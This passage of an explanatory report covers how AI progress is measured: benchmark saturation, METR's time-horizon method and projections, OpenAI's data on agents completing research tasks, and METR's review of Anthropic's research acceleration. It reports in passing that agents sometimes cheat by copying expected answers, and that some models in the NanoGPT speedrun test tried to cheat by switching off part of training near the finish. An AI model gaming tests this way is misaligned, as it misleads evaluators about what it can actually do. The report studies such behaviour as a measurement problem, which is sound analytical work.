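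Test designers can choose to some extent between sensitivity and range. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, questions of similar difficulty make a test very sensitive over a narrow range of ability. Questions of widely varying difficulty cover a broader range, but the results are noisier because there are only a few questions at each level.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose even faster than this would suggest, from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. If the index grew at its usual pace over that time, the benchmark would need a slope of about 0.4, twice that of ARC-AGI. Either the problems are unusually similar in difficulty for an AI, or models improved faster at mathematics than at most other things. Corrections to the problem set also account for some of the rise.

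Saturation is stronger evidence when it happens on a series of increasingly hard tests. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, in March 2023, but only 1% on practice papers for a difficult American school competition. GPT-5 scored 91% on those papers in August 2025, but 27% on the easier tiers of FrontierMath. Thirteen months later, Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4. Leaked questions may have raised scores on the public tests, but they can't easily explain the whole sequence. A prediction that models would stop at one of these levels would have been wrong.

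Very low scores deserve as much caution as very high ones. A model scoring near zero can improve a good deal before its score rises. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 0.4% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Less than five months later, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had yet done well on them. If every current AI fails a test, that is good evidence of what they can't do now, but only weak evidence that next year's models will fail it too.

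A saturated benchmark doesn't show how far a model's abilities exceed what it tests, or what else the model can do. ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change in the abilities of frontier models but declined to call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended.

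When a model saturates a test of dangerous abilities, the developer also loses some reassurance. If a model fails most tasks on a hacking benchmark even after its testers have tried hard to elicit its best performance, the developer has some evidence that it can't do worse things outside the test. Once a model passes nearly all the tasks, the developer can no longer tell from the score whether the next model is slightly or much more dangerous.

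## Projecting the time-horizon trend

Benchmarks saturate quickly, and a point on Epoch AI's index means nothing outside the index. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for the same work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in that unit, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's chart of these horizons is one of the best-known arguments that AI will soon carry out long projects without direction, the first item on the checklist.

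### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with tasks whose difficulty it can express as the time a person takes to complete them. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical instructions. A program scores each result.

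METR then times skilled professionals on the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR typically collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, it has no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead.

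Next, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers choose a harness for the model, try the model on a small practice set and fix any failures unrelated to its ability. They then run it six times on each task in the main set and check the runs for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

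Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and P is 50%. A computer finds the h and b that best match the successes and failures. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

### Why the 50% and 80% horizons differ so much

METR's first estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, was 289 minutes, or 4 hours 49 minutes. Suppose that a model with this horizon has an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the formula gives:

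b × (log2 289 − log2 27) = ln 4

b × 3.42 = 1.39, so b ≈ 0.41

With this value of b, halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. The model has even odds at 289 minutes, and reaching odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, takes nearly three and a half halvings, which shortens the task to 27 minutes. The same curve gives the model a 71% chance on a one-hour task, 43% on an eight-hour task and 22% on a 40-hour task. Because its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, a modest change in the required success rate makes a large difference to the horizon.

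Two models can therefore look far apart at one success rate and nearly equal at another. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's original figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The model in the example has more than twice GPT-5's 50% horizon but would seem hardly any better to someone who needed an 80% success rate.

### What a horizon does not measure

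In a 16-hour horizon, the hours measure how long the task takes a person, not how long an AI can run alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent could also run for a week without achieving anything, and this wouldn't lengthen its horizon.

Repeating a task does not make it longer. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix exposes another fault, so the next step depends on everything learned so far.

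The people in METR's tests also start with no knowledge of the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, who may need hours for something a colleague familiar with the code could do quickly. An eight-hour horizon is therefore less than a day of an experienced employee's work. The writer Ramez Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference could be as much as tenfold. A 16-hour horizon would then equal about an hour and a half of work by someone who knew the project well.

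A model with a given 50% time horizon tends to succeed consistently at some tasks of that length and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more widely. A model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

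This weakens the earlier point that an attacker can make up for an unreliable model by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 99.9% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, ten attempts would solve at most about two-thirds of the tasks. Attackers who can choose among many targets are better off, since they only need to find one that the model can handle.

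### The series since GPT-4

The table gives METR's estimates on the 1.1 suite. METR published the first five in January 2026, before it corrected a statistical mistake in March. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
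| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable |

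Time horizons are clearly rising, but the recent estimates are very imprecise. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so these two figures alone can't rule out that the models were equally good. Anthropic released them only two and a half months apart, so a doubling time calculated from that pair would be alarmingly short, with almost no evidence to support it.

The intervals widen because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. The 1.1 suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of them and estimated the length of the rest. By April 2026 the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) was warning in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete.

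METR calculates the *doubling time* by drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the frontier models' horizons, plotted against their release dates. The result depends on where the line starts and which tasks the models attempted:

| Models included | 170 older tasks | 228 newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

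The older and newer estimates since 2019 use the same figures for the earliest models, which METR did not retest. In the other two rows, the new set of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth. The estimates for GPT-4 fell and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers them an improvement overall.

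METR's next large update, published on 20 November, was Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. According to the same coverage, the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months.

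METR's chart also omits some frontier models. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a time-horizon estimate included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR has limited staff and publishes only estimates it is willing to stand behind.

### Working out a projection

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, anyone can project it with one formula:

H = H0 × 2^(months/D)

H0 is the horizon at the start and D is the doubling time in months. To find how long the horizon takes to reach a chosen length H, turn the formula round:

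months = D × log2(H/H0)

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, counts a work-week as 40 hours, a work-month as 167 and a work-year as 2,000. A time horizon of 16 hours would have to grow by a factor of 10.4, or 3.4 doublings, to reach a work-month. That would take about 12 months if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and about 24 if it doubled every seven.

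The table repeats the calculation for other task lengths and for 80% success, where Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at four hours. It uses three doubling times from METR, which are 89 days, 109 days and the seven months METR originally gave for the whole period since 2019.

| Target | Doublings needed | D = 2.9 months | D = 3.6 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-week at 50% | 1.3 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |
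| Work-month at 50% | 3.4 | 10 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Work-year at 50% | 7.0 | 20 months | 25 months | 49 months |
| Work-week at 80% | 3.3 | 10 months | 12 months | 23 months |
| Work-month at 80% | 5.4 | 16 months | 19 months | 38 months |
| Work-year at 80% | 9.0 | 26 months | 32 months | 63 months |

Counting from spring 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a work-month in spring 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or in spring 2028 if it doubles every seven. The 80% horizon would get there in late 2027 or the middle of 2029. It starts at four hours, a quarter of the 50% horizon's 16, so it needs two more doublings to reach any target. These add seven months at the faster pace and 14 at the slower.

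A later starting point gives similar dates. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest available models can do tasks that take 30 to 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, going from the middle of his range to a work-month takes 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at D = 3.6 and 16 at D = 7. Counting from late 2026, that gives summer 2027 or early 2028. Todd converted one measure into another, so his estimate may include errors from both.

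The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a rough check on the pace. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The check isn't independent, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured. But it can track the newest models without METR's long tasks, which are scarce.

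One can also test the formula on the recent past. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. With a doubling time of seven months, the best model would have reached about 17 hours at the end of 2026, and Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. METR's chart reached its 16-hour limit in May 2026. The seven-month doubling time was therefore too slow for this period, though METR's warning about long horizons applies here too.

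These dates are extrapolations, and their precision is easy to overrate. *The Customer Is the Builder* gives a range for each date by refitting the trend to 10,000 random resamplings of the models. The ranges account for the choice of models but not for the choice of tasks, which changed METR's doubling time by a fifth.

Even if the projection is accurate, a 50% horizon of 167 hours would mean only that a model completes about half of the self-contained software tasks that take an outsider a month. That falls short of the repeated success the checklist requires.

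### Are the tasks too tidy?

Many people take METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Nathan Witkin disputes this in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, partly because he thinks METR's tasks are unrealistic. Real work involves other people, unstated requirements and results that no program can score.

METR concedes most of this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies also suggests a very large gap.

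METR answers that it found similar exponential growth in other kinds of task, though from different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of office work is a hundredth of the horizon for software, it is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at D = 3.6 and nearly four at D = 7. On this view, untidy work would still reach the projected horizons, but later.

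The delay is that short only if the other kinds of work improve at the same rate, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Epoch AI found its evidence of faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, and warned that the finding might not apply elsewhere. A time horizon may not even make sense for some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian point out that, for tasks about understanding video, METR found little connection between how long a task takes a person and whether an AI succeeds at it. Another research team found the same for a broad range of tasks from the labour market. If an AI is about as likely to fail a ten-minute task as a three-hour one, its ability can't be summarised by the length of task it can complete.

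Witkin's objection weakens forecasts about jobs more than it weakens the checklist's items on hacking and AI research, because METR's suite includes cybersecurity and machine learning tasks.

### Is success half the time enough?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised the chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, days after METR added Mythos Preview to it and some commentators declared it broken. He calls a 50% success rate a low bar. He argues that unreliability has been the main problem with generative AI, so a chart that accepts failure half the time leaves out what matters most. He adds that METR's tasks were too easy for Mythos only at the 50% level, with plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%.

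METR replies that it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately with its current tasks. It would need many more, and they would have to be very short. For instance, extending the curve in the earlier example to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which reflects the curve's shape more than the model's ability. Faulty tasks would also matter much more. If 2% of the short tasks had scoring errors that rejected correct answers, a perfect model could never reach 99%.

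METR also says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. Its figures are consistent with this. From GPT-5 to Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew about sevenfold, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 16 hours, and the 80% horizon grew nearly tenfold, from 25 minutes to four hours. METR changed its tasks in between, so the match is only approximate. It is still an assumption that the trend holds at 99%.

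How much the 50% bar matters depends on the consequences of failure. A company that wants to replace an accountant needs something close to Marcus's standard, while an attacker who can retry unnoticed can manage with much lower reliability. For a long plan with no second chance, such as RAND's extinction scenarios, even the 80% horizon overstates what an AI could reliably do.

An agent can sometimes pass a task by cheating, for instance by finding the expected answer and copying it. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and human reviewers decide whether to change the scores. Their decisions can greatly affect the results when cheating is common.

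Suppose that on 16-hour tasks, 35 of every 100 runs succeed honestly, 30 cheat and 35 fail. Suppose also that the odds of success double whenever the task is half as long. The same runs then give three different horizons:

| Treatment of the runs that cheat | Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 35% | 9 hours |
| Leave them out | 50% | 16 hours |
| Count them as successes | 65% | 30 hours |

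The gap between the lowest and highest values equals about six months of progress at D = 3.6. Counting cheats as failures is the cautious choice for claims about what a model can do, since a model that copied an answer hasn't shown that it could work it out. But the model might have succeeded without cheating, so the lowest figure could understate its ability. An agent that often cheats is worrying whatever its time horizon.

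### How good is human time as a ruler?

METR treats the length of each task as known, though it often rests on a few human attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a member of the forum LessWrong, estimates the effect of errors in these human times. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up, and METR's averages leave them out.

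The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, correcting them lowers every point on the chart equally and leaves the slope unchanged. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the projected dates by about four months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or eight if it is 7 months. Choosing between those two doubling times changes the projected date for a work-month by a year, so an error in the doubling time matters more than one in the starting point.

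ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, METR would have underestimated the length of its longest tasks in particular, and the true trend would be steeper than the chart shows.

METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, estimated from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks, and their version predicted held-out results better. Their curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for the models.

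A tenfold increase on METR's chart therefore doesn't always represent the same improvement. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models from around the time of GPT-4 made gains in the easier range, so the chart overstates how much some of them improved. For the strongest models, the old and new methods produce nearly the same results.

Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling the results almost exactly matched METR's chart, so the steady progress doesn't depend on measuring in hours. But they doubt that hours will keep working as a unit for longer tasks. Their data stop at about 30 hours, and the step in difficulty from 30 hours to 300 may not equal the step from three to 30. If the relationship between task length and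 difficulty flattens again, horizons could shoot up without much real improvement. If it steepens, they could stall while the models continue to get better.

How agents fail on long tasks is also uncertain. If an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours failed at a constant rate, every extra 16 hours of work would halve its chance of success. Its 80% horizon would be about five hours, close to the four that Naam gives for Mythos Preview. The type of curve METR uses, fitted to horizons of 16 and four hours, looks much the same over that range. But for a task of one work-month, that curve gives a 9% chance of success, while the constant rate gives less than 0.1%. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, horizon curves alone can't show how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, but repeated runs can, given certain assumptions.

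## Checking test scores against real work

METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than real work. Transformer notes that few of them require the agent to use a limited resource efficiently, and few penalise mistakes. Lee adds that goals in a real workplace can change during a project. In September 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how agents handle the work of the companies' own researchers, so we can now compare the test scores with results from less tidy work.

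### How agents do on OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, used an AI classifier to judge how often coding agents succeeded at tasks its research staff had given them. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the four-to-eight-hour group, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks.

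OpenAI's November update gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models. So some programming work is still hard for agents, even though developers have concentrated on programming. Code for a large existing system has to work with the rest of that system,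 which a self-contained programming test rarely requires.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which jobs researchers give agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). If researchers learn which jobs agents handle well and delegate more of those, success rates rise even if the models are no better. But if they trust agents more and give them harder jobs of the same length, success rates understate the progress.

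Researchers value the agents. At the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. That is close to OpenAI's High threshold for AI research, which a model meets if it helps as much as giving every researcher such an engineer. But the sample was small, the question was hypothetical, and the company that makes the model asked it.

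People still supplied most of the important ideas. Pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. Researchers also complained that agents lacked "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing.

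### Naam's 16 minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that such data prove the well-known forecasting charts wrong about real work. He estimates the longest task agents can complete 80% of the time. His estimate is 16 minutes for OpenAI's researchers and about nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

He compares these with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule that five points correspond to one doubling. The index-based estimates are nearly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long. The original version of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress from the AI Futures Project, overestimates the real horizon by a factor of more than 100.

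One can check the OpenAI figure roughly by drawing a curve like METR's through the two success rates for October. Take 2.8 hours (170 minutes) and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks:

odds at 2.8 hours = 0.46/0.54 ≈ 0.85

odds at 5.7 hours = 0.35/0.65 ≈ 0.54

Each halving of the length therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.58. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. Raising the odds from 0.85 to 4 takes about 3.4 halvings, which reduces 170 minutes to about 16. Naam reached the same figure by a different method, so the exact match is partly luck, but his estimate is clearly reasonable.

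The same sum gives very different pictures of progress at 50% and 80%:

| Estimated horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. This fits Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. It also shows how much his argument depends on the 80% threshold. At 50%, the doubling time is shorter than METR's original seven months. But each estimate is based on two numbers, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the two-to-eight-hour range those numbers cover.

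### Do Naam's adjustments matter?

An agent can fail a short task for reasons unrelated to the task's length. A researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or one of the agent's tools may break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such cases, and says uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

The rough calculation supports him. If 15% of the tasks were impossible as given, whatever their length, leaving them out would raise October's success rates from 46% and 35% to about 54% and 41%, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 33. That doubling accounts for only a small part of a 33-fold gap.

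A more serious problem is that Naam combines very different kinds of work into one horizon. Suppose agents succeed at 90% of one kind of short task and 45% of another, and the first kind makes up 60% of the work. The overall success rate is 72%, so there may be no 80% horizon at all, even though a manager could safely delegate most of the work. The sixteen-minute horizon applies to tasks picked at random from OpenAI's research, but researchers choose which tasks to delegate. They may know that an agent can watch a training run for hours but can't write certain kinds of code.

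The two sets of human times may also measure different things. METR times newcomers to a project, who by Naam's own estimate could take up to ten times as long as an insider. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the work, a tenfold correction would cut the gap from 33 times to about three. That remaining gap would be 1.7 doublings, or about six months of progress at METR's faster pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Ten is the top of Naam's range, so the remaining gap could be larger.

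This correction makes METR's chart look less wrong, but the agents are no more useful than before. To estimate when AI could replace an AI company's own researchers, the relevant measure is how long an insider takes.

### What a lower starting point does to the projection

A work-month of 167 hours is about 626 times as long as 16 minutes. It takes 9.3 doublings to get there from 16 minutes, and 5.4 from the four hours that Claude Mythos Preview managed on METR's tasks.

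| 80% horizon at the start | Doublings to a work-month | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours, on METR's tasks | 5.4 | 19 months | 38 months |
| 16 minutes, at OpenAI | 9.3 | 33 months | 65 months |
| 9 minutes, at Google | 10.1 | 36 months | 71 months |

Counting from October 2026, agents at OpenAI would reach a horizon of one work-month in mid-2029 or early 2032, compared with late 2027 or mid-2029 from METR's starting point. So starting with a horizon one-fifteenth as long delays the result by a few years, if the growth rate is the same.

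The growth rate is therefore the more important part of Naam's case. If the 80% horizon at OpenAI doubled only every 19 months, it would take nearly 15 years to reach a work-month. Seven months of data, with a changing mix of tasks, can't support a forecast that long. But they are a good reason not to assume that reliability in real work will improve as fast as scores on METR's tasks.

### Judgement, and value for money

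METR's update of 20 November also went beyond tidy programming tasks. It included tasks that require judgement, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than experts on these. This fits OpenAI's low success rate for building test environments and its researchers' complaints about taste.

METR has also proposed a way to measure research ability in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget includes the cost of running the AI, computing power for experiments and human labour.

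For a first test, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% cut took people about 16 hours, including time spent on failed ideas, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let six AI models work alone on a version from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run.

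Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from two older models turned out to be noise. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. Some models also tried to cheat, for instance by switching off part of the training just before the finish.

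The low figures are evidence that these models couldn't do much research by themselves, even on a problem with an automatic score. But volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements, and METR didn't test the stronger models that came out later in 2026. METR also tested AI working alone, whereas most researchers use AI as an assistant.

### METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic

METR also produced the main evidence on the other side. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and records of research that AI had done largely by itself. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

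The Indian Express quotes the central finding of METR's 5 November report, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's broader judgement is that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than a confidence interval around a trend line of test scores because it also allows for doubts about the evidence.

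Unreleased models account for part of the result. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer internal models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that reading hard to defend.

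Nobody outside Anthropic could have tried these models, so outsiders' impressions of Claude could not have taken them into account. OpenAI staff may also have been using an unreleased model. Agent spending per researcher there rose steeply in late July, and Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra.

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently, as Rodriguez explains in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, Ord puts the speed-up at about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of its evidence that Anthropic had let it publish.

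Ord's reading also fits the fact that the speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models. METR says Anthropic may have been catching up. OpenAI's index of its own models rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. That is only 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the field, although the two indexes use different tests. But OpenAI's researchers used agents only modestly until the summer, so most of that period was too early to show much effect from them.

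### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR's best guess is that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, though it calls this number very uncertain. On a simple reading, AI contributes 80% of the extra pace. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI would add 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. With Ord's figure of 1.4, AI alone would make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

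METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also seems to point to AI, because scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the timing is weaker evidence than it looks.

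Anthropic's employees describe much larger gains. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately.

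Even if the 12-fold figure is accurate, the overall pace might only double. By the bottleneck formula from the discussion of AI research, this would happen if 55% of the work became 12 times faster and the rest took as long as before.

The amount of code is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note published by METR, Kwa (2026) calculates from this figure that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

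The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation. Naam reports their finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. The two explanations may overlap, since spending on running agents counts as both an input and a use of AI. Separating them would require knowing how much progress the same staff and computers would have made without AI.

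### What Anthropic removed from the report

Outsiders can't work this out for themselves, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages. It says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. This is especially true of the 80% figure.

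Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies speed up too. Naam calls the cuts irresponsible. McCandlish's reason is plausible, but the cuts also protected Anthropic's commercial secrets while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

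There are some reasons to trust METR here. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR refuses payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, which the company probably didn't want to hear. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked part of the finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by the results. However, he could test only the rise in scores, not its cause.

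Anthropic's threshold for AI research is two years of progress in one year. In August the company said it was below the threshold. METR calculated 1.97 years from the company's private numbers, which is just below it. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic later said, in the filing for its share sale, that it had crossed the threshold. Since then, people have disagreed less about whether Anthropic has sped up than about why, and about what the faster progress amounts to outside tests.

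### Unreliable agents and faster research

Naam's 16 minutes and METR's 1.9 mostly measure different things. Naam's figure reflects how often agents finish real tasks alone, while METR's reflects how quickly models improve on tests when people use AI to help build those models. An agent can be useful to a researcher well before it can reliably finish tasks alone.

Suppose that a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and she needs 20 minutes to check its work. When the agent fails, she does the task herself. Her average time is:

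20 + (0.54 × 180) ≈ 117 minutes

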